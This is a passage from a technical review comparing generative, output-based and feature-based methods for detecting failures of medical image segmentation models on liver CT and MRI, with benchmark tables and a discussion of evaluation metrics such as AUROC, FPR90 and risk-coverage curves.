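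| Test set | Transformer, 4 halvings | Diffusion, 4 halvings | Transformer, 3 halvings | Diffusion, 3 halvings | Diffusion, 2 halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Head MRI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Hippocampus MRI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Intensities reduced to 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top slices blanked | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
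| Strong noise | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mildest noise | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Flipped left to right | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With three halvings instead of four, the transformer rated every head MRI scan as more probable than ordinary head CT. Even with four halvings, its AUROC for detecting strong noise was 0.46, compared with 0.98 in the group's earlier paper. The retrained version had a larger codebook and a different form of attention, among other changes, and the paper does not establish which of them mattered. A hospital therefore could not assume that a retrained screen has the same strengths and weaknesses as the old one.

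With the same number of halvings, diffusion matched or beat the transformer on every test. It also worked with three halvings, but with two it failed on sets made up largely of very dark voxels. The group attributes this failure to the same amount of noise hiding less in a larger grid, which let the network restore these scans from many noise levels. Grid size matters for body CT because the scans are bigger. A scan of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels still has 32,768 grid positions after four halvings. The transformer could be trained on 13,068 positions but not on 100,672, while the diffusion model handled both.

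The two methods' maps also differ in how well they locate faults. The 2023 transformer paper describes its maps as sensible, but the later paper found that the transformer maps often missed the fault, especially where part of the head was absent, because the transformer assigns high probability to simple regions such as blank ones. In one example the map marked the border of the missing piece but not the piece itself, perhaps because a blank code is easy to predict once the codes before it are blank. The diffusion maps, which compare voxels directly, marked the missing parts at full resolution.

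All the models took less than 30 seconds per scan, which is practical for a hospital and far below the hour and a half estimated above for GAN inversion. But the test used the same artificial corruptions as before and did not compare the diffusion scores with segmentation errors.

### What newer diffusion work changes

Javid and colleagues explain why denoising error can mislead in the same way as likelihood. For an ideal denoiser, they show that the average error on foreign images minus the average error on familiar ones has two parts:

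gap = (difference in how hard the images are to denoise) + (mismatch between the two kinds of image)

The mismatch is never negative, but the first part of the gap can be. If foreign images are so much easier to denoise that the first part is −5 while the mismatch is 2, the gap is −3 and the foreign images get the lower error. This happens with dark scans. It might also happen with a large pool of ascites, since an even grey area is easier to restore than liver with its vessels, but nobody has tested this.

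Their remedy is a second score that measures how strongly the features in an inner layer of the denoiser respond to very slight changes to the noisy input in several directions. Combining this score with the denoising error improved the average AUROC by about six percentage points over the best competing method and took less than a thirtieth of that method's running time. The tests used everyday images, so the benefit for CT is unknown.

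Abdi and colleagues leave out the denoising. Their program moves an image towards noise in five steps and records the network's noise predictions and how quickly they change along the way. It flags images for which these values are unusual. This took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a diffusion method that reconstructs the image. When the foreign images showed diseases or other classes left out of the training set, the average AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for reconstruction. The method has so far worked only on small 2D images, and it doesn't show where in the image the problem is.

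Flow matching also saves time, because it learns a straighter path between noise and image and so needs fewer steps. *VariaFlow* (2026) uses it to make several restorations of each brain MRI scan and measure how much they vary. The paper reports better detection of strokes and tumours, with fewer false positives, than earlier diffusion and flow methods.

### Repainting the liver

The closest diffusion study to the liver problem is Joshi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically constrained liver CT anomaly detection using healthy priors with diffusion-based inpainting*. It looks for tumours by replacing the liver in each slice with a healthy one and comparing the two. The method has four stages:

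1. A diffusion model learns what a healthy abdomen looks like from 13,141 slices of 911 people with normal scans.
2. A segmentation program, TotalSegmentator, outlines the liver. The diffusion model erases everything inside the outline and paints in healthy liver that fits the surroundings.
3. A small encoder-decoder receives both the original and the repainted slice and produces a healthy version of the original liver. It learned to do this from healthy slices only.
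4. The difference between the original and this healthy version, after some smoothing and clean-up, marks the suspected tumour.

On 1,000 slices with tumours from 109 patients in a public collection, the marked areas had an average Dice score of 0.60 against the true tumours. The AUROC for telling tumour pixels from other liver pixels was 0.86. The average Dice score was 0.34 for the smallest quarter of tumours and 0.80 for the largest.

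Repainting did little by itself. Without the third stage, the Dice score fell to 0.22 and the AUROC to 0.50, which is chance. A repainted liver differs from the original everywhere because the model invents new vessels and texture, and these differences evidently obscured the tumour. Joshi and colleagues quote about half a second per slice for the final stages, but the repainting before them takes 26 seconds per slice. A scan with 48 liver slices would need about 21 minutes. They also appear to have used the test slices to choose the cut-off for marking tumours, which would make the Dice score somewhat optimistic.

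The AUROC of 0.86 is not directly comparable with the 0.67 and 0.69 that GAN inversion reached for ascites and needles, because it was calculated over pixels within slices that all contain a tumour, while the GAN inversion figures were calculated over whole slices. The inpainting study included no healthy test slices, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

Hong and colleagues leave methods for finding disease out of their survey because that is a task in its own right, whereas an OOD detector assists another model by identifying inputs that model cannot handle. If a model that treats every tumour as abnormal were used as a screen, it would flag most liver cancer patients. Training it on scans with tumours might fix this, but it would then no longer detect tumours.

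The dependence on TotalSegmentator is harder to remove. The method scores only what lies inside TotalSegmentator's liver outline, and TotalSegmentator is itself a segmentation model that can fail silently. If the outline wrongly includes ascites, the repainting replaces the fluid with liver, and the difference might reveal the mistake. But if the outline leaves out part of an enlarged left lobe, the method never repaints or compares the missing part.

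## Detectors that read the segmentation model instead of the scan

Two groups of detectors use the segmentation model's response to a scan, which generative screens do not consider. Output-based detectors measure how uncertain or inconsistent the model's predictions are, and feature-based detectors measure how unusual its internal activations are. Most of these methods need far less computation than a generative screen, so a hospital needs a reason to choose the generative screen instead.

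### Confidence from a single prediction

For a voxel with a probability p of being liver, the maximum softmax probability is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is near 1 when the network is confident either way. To get one score for a scan of N voxels, Woodland and colleagues in 2024 averaged this value and subtracted the result from 1:

s(x) = 1 − (1/N) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

The formula uses only the scores that the network already produces. On liver CT, the calculation took about 2.3 seconds per scan without a graphics processor.

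Averaging hides local errors here too. Suppose the model wrongly includes 100 ml of ascites in a liver mask and is unsure about all of it. Even a good outline of a liver with a surface of 800 cm² has 160 ml of uncertain voxels if the model is unsure within 1 mm on either side of the border. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova et al., 2023) averaged a related measure, entropy, over the predicted mask only. This excludes the background but leaves nothing to average when the mask is empty. The paper gave scans with empty masks a score of 0, which ranks them as the safest.

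Temperature scaling divides the network's two scores for each voxel, z₁ for liver and z₀ for background, by a number T before converting them into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀)/T)

A gap of 5 between the scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.993 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 10. With only two classes, changing T keeps voxels in the same order of certainty but changes how much each contributes to the average.

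The energy score also uses the size of the two scores, which the softmax discards:

E = −T log(e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₀/T))

Scores of 10 and 5 give the same probability as scores of 2 and −3, but at T = 1 their energies are about −10 and −2. The higher energy, −2, means the network responded weakly to both classes, which might happen with unfamiliar tissue. But both refinements did worse than the plain softmax on the MD Anderson scans that Woodland and colleagues tested.

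### Disagreement between several predictions

Monte Carlo dropout, which Cangalovic and colleagues used on rotated scans, segments a scan several times with a different random part of the network switched off each time. If voxel i gets the probabilities pᵢ₁ to pᵢₘ in M passes, with average p̄ᵢ, their spread is

uᵢ = √[(1/M) Σₘ (pᵢₘ − p̄ᵢ)²]

and the scan's score is the average of uᵢ over all voxels. Woodland and colleagues used five passes. The prostate MRI study, *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, used 50. The method works only if the network has dropout layers, which do this switching, so engineers cannot add it to every finished model. More passes do not always help. On MRI of the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution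 silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, got an AUROC of 0.40 with ten passes and 0.12 with 100.

An ensemble replaces the repeated passes with M separately trained networks and can use the same formula. It multiplies the computation needed for both training and segmentation by M.

Engineers can also compare the finished masks. If A₁ to Aₘ are the masks from the M networks, the pairwise Dice score is

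s(x) = 1 − average of Dice(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) over all M(M − 1)/2 pairs

Suppose five networks outline a 1,500 ml liver and two of them also include 150 ml of ascites. Four of the ten pairs agree exactly and the other six have a Dice of 0.95, so the average is 0.97 and s is 0.03. Uncertainty along the border affects s only where it changes a mask. Pairwise surface Dice uses surface Dice in the same formula, and Bennett and colleagues included it in their test on routine liver CT. Researchers are still studying the volume version, as in *Fast and Reliable Failure Detection for Image Segmentation Using Pairwise Dice Similarity* (Di Noto, Cherabier and colleagues, 2026).

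Ensembles have done well at finding actual failures. In *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), five networks were trained on different parts of the data and tested on CT and MRI scans from outside sources. Disagreement between the networks identified structures whose Dice was below 0.7, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, and was more effective than a single network's entropy. These figures leave out structures that the networks missed entirely, 75 for one network design and 88 for another, because a structure absent from the output has no uncertainty to measure. For the liver, flagging every empty mask would catch complete misses.

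Errors that all the networks share are harder to catch. If all five include the ascites, s is 0, the same as for a perfect outline. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) found that segmentation models whose pretrained encoders came from the same release made errors in the same places more often than other models did. On a heart segmentation task, the Dice overlap between two models' errors was about 0.4 higher when their encoders came from the same release. Agreement between five copies of one design is therefore weaker evidence that an outline is correct than agreement between five unrelated models.

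Ensembles can also flag many scans. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined different segmentation programs and discarded the most uncertain outlines. This removed 35% of outlines when the researchers used entropy to measure uncertainty and about 26% when they used variance or mutual information. Whether such a system saves time depends on how long a reader takes to check and correct a flagged outline compared with drawing one by hand.

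### Distance from the training scans

A segmentation network first compresses a scan and then expands the compressed description into a mask. The numbers at the narrowest point are its bottleneck features. A feature-based detector measures how far a new scan's features z lie from those of the training scans, whose mean is μ and covariance Σ. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

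The covariance matters because features tend to vary together. If two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2), because features this strongly correlated rarely take large values of opposite sign.

González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, applied this to nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures a segmentation network automatically. They trained it on 160 chest CT scans. The detector works in three steps:

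1. nnU-Net divides each scan into overlapping patches. For each patch, the program saves the bottleneck features and averages neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 remain.
2. It calculates μ and Σ from the training patches.
3. For a new scan, it calculates a distance for each patch, assigns this value to the patch's voxels and averages over the scan.

Limiting the number of features to 10,000 keeps computation time short. In the 2022 study, estimating the covariance took just over a minute for 10,000 features and nearly two hours for 20,000. The patch distances also form a map, but it shows only the general area because each patch was 256 voxels wide, half the width of a typical CT slice.

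With a threshold meant to let 95% of ordinary scans through, Mahalanobis distance also let through 5% of 120 scans from other sources, compared with 18% for Monte Carlo dropout and 58% for the softmax. However, the group had set the threshold on only four scans. In 2022, they set it on the training scans instead and retested on 70 of the 120. Mahalanobis distance let through 4% of these, Monte Carlo dropout 79% and the softmax 84%. The result for Mahalanobis distance changed little between the two tests, while the result for dropout depended heavily on how the group ran the test.

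The 2022 study also added other kinds of unfamiliar scan. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind from ordinary scans, and the last column gives the share of each kind that the Mahalanobis distance did not flag.

| Unfamiliar scans | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Mahalanobis | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two public Covid-19 collections | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 4% |
| Artificial artefacts | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 45% |
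| Artificial changes of shape and position | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 24% |
| Covid-19 patients at another hospital | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 14% |
| Other lung diseases at that hospital | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 18% |
| Spleen CT | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 7% |
| Colon CT | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0% |

González and colleagues reported that the method flagged many unfamiliar scans that the model had segmented well and missed ordinary scans that the model had segmented badly. The method also gave similar scores to patients with Covid-19 and those with other lung diseases, although the segmentations were much worse for the second group. Feature distance, like a generative score, measures how unfamiliar a scan is, which only indirectly predicts whether the segmentation will fail.

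### The same idea on liver scans

The MD Anderson group applied the method to liver MRI. With 98,304 features per scan, the covariance matrix has nearly 10 billion entries. Inverting it took 2.6 hours, storing the result required 75.5 GB, and the AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. The likely reason is that 337 training scans can differ from one another along at most 336 independent directions. In every other direction the estimated variance is close to zero. The formula in effect divides by that variance, so the slight differences that a new scan always has in some of those directions produce a huge distance. The average distance was about 1,200 for training scans but about 1.5 billion for new ones, whether the model segmented them well or badly.

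Principal component analysis (PCA) solves this by finding the directions in which the training scans vary most and discarding the rest. With 256 components, the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.93 and the calculation took under three seconds. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, an earlier workshop paper by Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023), reported an AUROC of 0.90 with two components. The region within one standard deviation of the training average contained 12 of the 13 well-segmented scans, but 5 of 23 other scans that physicians had flagged for poor image quality. Those 23 had no reference outlines, so nobody knows whether the model failed on them.

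Woodland and colleagues also tried a distance that does not assume bell-shaped data. It is the straight-line distance from the new scan's features f(x) to those of the k-th nearest training scan, zₖ:

s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(zₖ)‖

On the same MRI model, this method reached 0.87 without reducing the features. It has to store the features of every training scan, which would take only about 130 MB here but raises questions about patient privacy. The best k was often 256. With 337 training scans, the score at that k reflects distance from the bulk of the training set more than from the closest matches.

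The table compares the methods on four liver models, using the best setting for each. A segmentation counts as a failure if its Dice score is below 0.95, or below 0.80 for the model with seven failures.

| Segmentation model and source of test scans | Failures | Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MRI model, MD Anderson | 14 of 27 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
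| Second MRI model, Houston Methodist | 7 of 352 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Third MRI model, Houston Methodist | 349 of 352 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| CT model, mostly MD Anderson | 22 of 248 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The group also trained variants of the first MRI model. For one variant, Monte Carlo dropout separated the failures perfectly, and an ensemble of five reached 0.96.

Feature distances were much better than the softmax on the Houston Methodist scans but slightly worse on those from MD Anderson. The 0.98 result is based on only three valid scans. The group also used the test scans to choose the best settings for the feature methods, such as the number of components. This favors those methods over the plain softmax, which has no settings to choose.

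That makes the CT result more discouraging for feature distances. For this model, trained on 2,840 scans, the best feature distance reached 0.68 even with chosen settings, against 0.72 for the softmax. With 22 failures, each figure has a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference means little. Neither method is good enough for an alarm, because flagging 90% of the failures would also have meant flagging 57% of the valid scans with the softmax and 74% with the Mahalanobis distance.

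The test was also hard, because the detectors had to separate good outlines from nearly good ones. The CT model's Dice averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so most of the 22 failures must have fallen just below 0.95. The result is therefore little evidence of how the detectors would handle a missing lobe.

The first MRI model had larger errors, and the methods' scores differed in how closely they tracked them. Woodland and colleagues compared each score with the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that one outline strays from the other. The correlation was 0.96 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.97 for the ensemble, which measure disagreement between predictions, but only 0.09 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.05 for the k-th neighbour, which measure distance in the features.

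Six of the 27 scans came from the patient with a large tumour and missing parts of the liver. Both feature distances rated these six as the most unusual, whatever their Dice scores. The features reflected the unusual anatomy in all six scans but did not show which ones the model had segmented well.

### What a generative model adds to a histogram

In 2023, Vasiliuk and colleagues published a benchmark with six tests on CT, using a model that outlines lung nodules, and seven on MRI, using a model that outlines a benign tumour near the ear. For each detector, they set a threshold that let 95% of ordinary scans through and measured the share of foreign scans that also passed. Random guessing would let through 95% of the foreign scans too.

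The best of the general-purpose methods, which included Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, let through 59% on average. Two methods designed for 3D medical images did better, at 38% and 31%. Intensity Histogram Features, a baseline that the group invented for comparison, let through only 25%. It uses no neural network. It counts the voxels in each intensity range, reduces the counts with PCA, and measures the distance to the nearest training scan's histogram.

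The table shows the share of foreign scans that each detector let through. SVD is a feature distance that first summarises the network's features by their singular values. MOOD-1 is a separate network trained to find artificial alterations pasted into normal scans.

| Foreign scans | Histogram | SVD | MOOD-1 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 0% | 0% | 12% | 51% |
| Liver CT | 51% | 13% | 56% | 93% |
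| Chest CT with Covid-19 | 54% | 75% | 51% | 58% |
| Chest CT from other scanners | 88% | 89% | 73% | 90% |
| Average of six CT tests | 43% | 42% | 36% | 68% |
| Average of seven MRI tests | 8% | 21% | 41% | 81% |

The histogram's lead comes from MRI, where a change of scanner can shift every brightness value. On CT, the histogram did no better than the two specialised methods.

The benchmark also gives detectors credit for flagging scans from other scanners, even when the model segments them well, whereas a screen should flag the scans that the model segments badly. On MRI from other scanners, the histogram flagged essentially every scan, a perfect result on the benchmark, although the model's average Dice fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. On CT from other scanners, the average Dice fell from 0.50 to 0.18, and the histogram missed 88% of the scans. The benchmark's scoring may also explain why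 ensembles did so badly here and so well in *IMPACT-Seg*. An ensemble responds to uncertainty about the outline, so it should give a low score to a scan from another scanner that the model handles well, which the benchmark counts as a miss.

The Wasserstein distance (WD), the generative screening score that worked best on liver CT, also compares histograms. Intensity Histogram Features compares the scan with past patients, while WD compares it with a reconstruction of the same patient. In principle, the reconstruction is the better reference. The amount of bone in a slice varies enough between patients to hide a needle of 400 white pixels. A good reconstruction would have about as much bone as the original, so the needle would be the main difference. But the actual reconstructions got bone wrong often enough to obscure needles, so the advantage may be small. A large pool of ascites might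 be detectable even without a reconstruction, since it adds thousands of pixels to the histogram in a range between fat and liver.

Nobody appears to have compared the generator with the histogram baseline on the same liver scans. Vasiliuk and colleagues left out reconstruction methods because these had done much worse than methods like MOOD-1 in a 2022 public challenge. Running the histogram baseline on the 2025 liver slices would take little computing and would show whether the generator improves detection. If it does not, the generator adds only a picture of what the scan should have looked like.

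*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) calculated Mahalanobis distances on radiomics features, which are standard measurements of intensity, texture and shape. Measuring inside the predicted mask worked better than measuring over the whole image. In one comparison, the shortfall from a perfect ranking of failures fell from 6.6 to 1.4. A liver mask that includes ascites would contain unusually dark voxels, and one that lacks most of the left lobe might have an unusual shape. A measurement of the scan alone cannot detect the second error.

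### How the two families compare

| | Generative screen | Output-based detector | Feature-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs from the segmentation model | Nothing | Voxel scores, or several masks | Internal features and the training scans |
| Shares its blind spots | No | Yes | Partly |
| Shows where the problem is | Yes, with a reconstruction in some versions | Yes, where predictions differ | Roughly, if it works on patches |
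| Flags harmless oddities | Often | Less often | Often |
| Extra computing per scan | From seconds to over an hour | From almost none to several more segmentations | Usually under a second, once the features exist |

The first row can determine the choice of detector, because a hospital that buys segmentation software may receive only the finished mask, without voxel scores or features. It could then use a generative screen or a histogram, or run a second product and compare the masks.

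The best argument for a generative screen is that it is independent of the segmentation network, so it can flag ascites even when the network confidently labels the fluid as liver. A feature-based detector can do this only if the network's encoder represents the fluid as unusual, and a network can learn to outline livers without encoding everything else in the abdomen. However, because the generative screen is independent of the network, it also raises more false alarms over harmless oddities.

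### Using them in sequence

These detectors have different weaknesses, so combining them may help. González and colleagues argued that uncertainty methods should complement their distance measure because it missed badly segmented scans from the familiar source. Neither of the two uncertainty methods they tried solved this problem, so it matters which method is combined with the distance measure.

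The prostate MRI study proposed first using a whole-scan uncertainty score to reject unsuitable scans, then using voxel-level uncertainty to highlight likely errors in the rest. At least 70% of wrongly labelled voxels had an entropy above 0.10, while at least 97% of correctly labelled ones had an entropy of 0.05 or below. Evidence for the first step was limited because the unsuitable scans came from ten healthy volunteers and covered only one other type of MRI.

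For liver CT, a sensible sequence would be:

1. Before segmentation, a histogram or a fast generative model rejects scans of the wrong body region and badly corrupted ones. Output-based detectors can fail on these, because several networks may agree on an empty mask.
2. Several networks segment the remaining scans, and pairwise Dice or surface Dice flags those on which they disagree.
3. For flagged scans only, a generative model reconstructs the slices in question so that a reader can see what is unusual.

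This order uses the generative model where it is strong and avoids relying on it for needles and ascites. Adding it as a further alarm for those cases would raise many false alarms for each extra failure it found. Suppose that, among 13 failures and 387 valid scans, an ensemble flags 70% of the failures and 10% of the valid scans. A generative screen with an AUROC of 0.68 might then flag 27% of the remaining failures and 10% of the remaining valid scans, which amounts to one more failure found and about 35 more false alarms. The ratio would improve if the generative model were better at detecting failures that the networks agree on, such as ascites that all of them label as liver, but none of these studies measured that.

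## Testing whether the screen catches real failures

Most results for generative screens come from tests where someone decided in advance which images were abnormal. To find out whether a screen catches a segmentation model's failures, a tester has to run the model, decide which of its outlines failed, and check whether the screen flagged those scans.

### What counts as a failure

The easiest label to collect is an attribute, such as the presence of a needle. Woodland and colleagues used attributes in both of their StyleGAN2 studies of liver CT. In 2023, they said they aimed to detect images on which a segmentation model is likely to fail, and in 2025 they used "anomalous" for features that cause such failures. But neither study reports segmentations of the test slices. The link to failure comes from the two patients on whom the 2021 model failed. Needles stood in for the stent as another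 source of metal artefacts.

The AUROCs of 0.67 for ascites and 0.69 for needles measure how well the score picks out those features, not the share of segmentation failures it catches. Calculating that share would require knowing how often the segmentation model fails on scans with and without each feature.

A Dice cutoff uses the model's actual output, but it requires a reference mask for every test scan. Woodland and colleagues (2024) preferred a cutoff of 0.95 because outlines above it are unlikely to need editing. They also considered 0.80 acceptable for clinical use, and they switched to it for any model with fewer than two scans at 0.95 or better.

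This rule had a large effect on two of their MRI models, which both averaged 0.90 on the same 352 scans. One model had three scans at 0.95 or better, so the higher cutoff applied and 349 scans counted as failures. The other had only one, so the lower cutoff applied and seven scans counted as failures, instead of the 351 that would have failed at 0.95. A detector therefore has to find the rare outline that needs no work from the first model, but the rare unusable outline from the second.

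Any cutoff puts some nearly identical scores in opposite classes, as a cutoff of 0.95 does with Dice scores of 0.949 and 0.951. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that many datasets have no natural cutoff, for instance because nobody has measured how much human annotators differ. They prefer to leave the score continuous.

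Physicians' judgement comes closest to the clinical question, and it can differ widely from Dice on how many segmentations are acceptable. *Eliminating Physician Dependency Bottlenecks in Automated Segmentation Quality Assurance* (Jockisch, Bramlet and Sedighi) reports that physicians accepted only 52.7% of 402 automatic segmentations, although about 90% had seemed acceptable by Dice. The abstract doesn't give the organ or the Dice cutoff, so the gap may be smaller for livers.

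Readers also differ from one another. In the evaluation by Bennett and colleagues, a radiologist with seven years of experience labelled 52 of 400 validation scans (13%) as failures. On the 400 internal test scans, a majority vote among three readers labelled only 13 (3%) as failures. The test scans were not much easier, since the same radiologist's own scores counted about 40 of them (10%) as failures, roughly three times as many as the vote did.

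### Slices, scans and patients

False alarms on single slices, the unit in the StyleGAN2 studies, add up over a whole scan even when they are rare. If a screen wrongly flags 2% of ordinary slices, any flagged slice rejects the scan, and the slices are independent, the share of valid 100-slice scans rejected is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

This figure can be much lower because neighbouring slices are similar. If the scores rose and fell together in blocks of ten slices, a scan would have ten independent chances of a false alarm, and the figure would be 18%. If all 100 slices always agreed, it would be 2%. The rate per slice is therefore a poor guide to the rate per scan, so a tester has to measure the rate per scan on whole scans.

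If slices were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of scans would require a threshold that flags about 0.05% of ordinary slices. The 2025 study had 17,037 ordinary slices from 50 patients, so only about nine would lie above that threshold. Nine slices are too few to set it reliably, especially since they could all come from one patient.

A screen could instead reject a scan only if several slices exceed the threshold. If each slice in a valid scan independently had a 2% chance of being flagged, about 5% of valid scans would have five or more flagged slices. The real figure would probably be higher, because poor reconstructions tend to affect consecutive slices. The rule could also miss a needle that lies flat within one or two slices.

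Scans from the same patient are not independent. The 352 MRI scans in the 2024 work came from 71 patients, about five each, and an unusual liver can cause the same error in every scan of that patient. Treating the scans as 352 independent tests makes the results look more certain than they are. Bennett and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one scan per patient.

### Why measures of success disagree

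AUROC measures how well a detector ranks failures above valid scans. Two other measures are common:

- Precision is the share of flagged scans that are failures. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from catching few failures to catching all of them. "Recall" is another name for sensitivity.
- FPR90 is the share of valid scans flagged when the threshold is set to catch at least 90% of failures. Lower is better.

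The 2024 results for the two MRI models show how much these can differ. The chance column gives the AUPRC of a detector that flags scans at random, which equals the share of failures in the test set.

| Failures | Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC by chance | FPR90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 349 of 352 | Mahalanobis, all features | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 7 of 352 | Mahalanobis, 32 components | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
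| 7 of 352 | k-th neighbour, averaged features | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Almost every scan in the first row was a failure, so flagging scans at random would have scored an AUPRC of 0.99, barely below the detector's 1.00. The AUROC of 0.69 is more informative, although it depends on only three valid scans. FPR90 can therefore only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and here it is 0.67 because the detector flagged two of the three.

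With seven failures, an AUPRC of 0.13 is more than six times the chance level. It is still low enough that most flagged scans would be false alarms, which the AUROC of 0.85 does not show. The k-th neighbour distance did better than the Mahalanobis distance on AUPRC but worse on FPR90. Catching at least 90% of seven failures means catching all seven, so FPR90 depends entirely on the hardest failure to detect, while AUPRC gives more weight to the failures with the highest scores.

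AUROC does not depend on the share of failures, so testers can use it to compare results from test sets with different failure rates. For the same reason, a hospital cannot use it to predict how many of its alarms will be false. The 2025 StyleGAN2 study compared equal numbers of abnormal and ordinary slices. This balance does not bias the AUROC, but an AUPRC from the same samples would have been far higher than in routine use, where failures are rare.

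### Risk-coverage curves

None of these measures considers how bad a failure is. Zenk and colleagues recommend one that does, the risk-coverage curve. Each scan i has a risk rᵢ, for which they use 1 minus the Dice score, and the screen accepts scans with a score s(xᵢ) up to the threshold τ:

coverage = accepted scans / all scans

selective risk = average rᵢ of the accepted scans

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk of accepted scans over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For a detector that ranks scans at random, the expected AURC is the average risk of the whole test set.

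Zenk and colleagues use four scans with risks of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72 to explain why rank-based measures are inadequate. A perfect detector accepts them in that order. Swapping the first two changes a rank correlation as much as swapping the last two, but it is a much worse mistake because the detector then accepts a poor outline before a good one. The AURC in the table is the simple average of the four selective risks.

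| Order of acceptance | Selective risk after 1, 2, 3 and 4 scans | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.10, 0.30, 0.43, 0.51 | 0.335 |
| Last two swapped | 0.10, 0.30, 0.44, 0.51 | 0.336 |
| First two swapped | 0.50, 0.30, 0.43, 0.51 | 0.435 |

AURC also falls if the segmentation model improves. Zenk and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a hospital uses the model and the detector together. But someone choosing a screen for a model already in use should compare AURCs only between detectors for that model. Otherwise, a detector might have a lower AURC only because it was paired with a better segmentation model. Readers' ratings can serve as the measure of risk if there are no reference masks.

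### The Zenk benchmark

Zenk and colleagues compared detectors on six public collections of MRI and CT scans, none of them for liver segmentation. They chose test scans likely to cause realistic failures. Some of the heart scans came from scanner makers absent from training, some of the prostate and Covid-19 scans came from new hospitals, and the brain scans included more low-grade tumours than the training set. The kidney scans were not chosen to differ from the training set, but were hard enough to produce failures. The sixth collection was a simplified set of single brain slices with artificial corruptions.

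The table gives the average AURC, multiplied by 100, for the five 3D collections. Quality regression is a network trained to predict the Dice score from a scan and its mask. The VAE in this benchmark learned from correct masks instead of scans.

| Detector | Brain tumour | Heart | Kidney tumour | Covid-19 | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Dice, five networks | 10.5 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
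| Pairwise Dice, Monte Carlo dropout | 11.3 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Quality regression, five networks | 11.0 | 13.1 | 9.1 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one network | 15.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| Average entropy, one network | 20.1 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 27.3 |
| VAE on masks, five networks | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 | 25.8 |

Pairwise Dice between five networks did best on every collection. Better outlines explain part of its lead over single-network detectors, but pairwise Dice also beat the other detectors that used the same five networks. The ranking changed little when Zenk and colleagues defined risk by boundary agreement instead of Dice.

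Mahalanobis distance ranked first among the detectors on most collections at distinguishing unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but it was not among the best at finding failures. This is direct evidence that relying on a novelty test can lead to choosing the wrong detector, which matters for generative screens because most of their published results come from novelty tests.

The benchmark provides little evidence about generative screens. Its only generative detector, the VAE, checks whether the predicted mask has a plausible shape and never receives the scan. The VAE's poor result therefore does not show how well a model of the scan, such as the head CT transformer, would perform. Zenk and colleagues discuss that transformer but did not test it.

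Pairwise Dice also missed some obvious errors. On one kidney scan, all five networks marked an extra kidney and masses outside the kidneys, so they agreed on a wrong outline. A generative screen might flag such a scan if something unusual in the image caused the error, but nobody has tested this on the benchmark.

### A test on routine liver scans

The closest test to real conditions is the one that Bennett and colleagues published as a preprint in June 2026. They evaluated a liver model that MD Anderson had put into use before the study began, and counted actual failures on routine scans. The study had these steps:

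1. The group took liver CT studies from July to December 2024 and filtered them as described earlier. From the 892 patients left, they drew 400 for validation and another 400 for the internal test, with one scan each.
2. They applied the same filters to scans received from outside hospitals in July and August 2025. This gave an external test set of 100 patients.
3. The model outlined the liver on every scan. It is an nnU-Net made up of five networks whose predictions the software combines.
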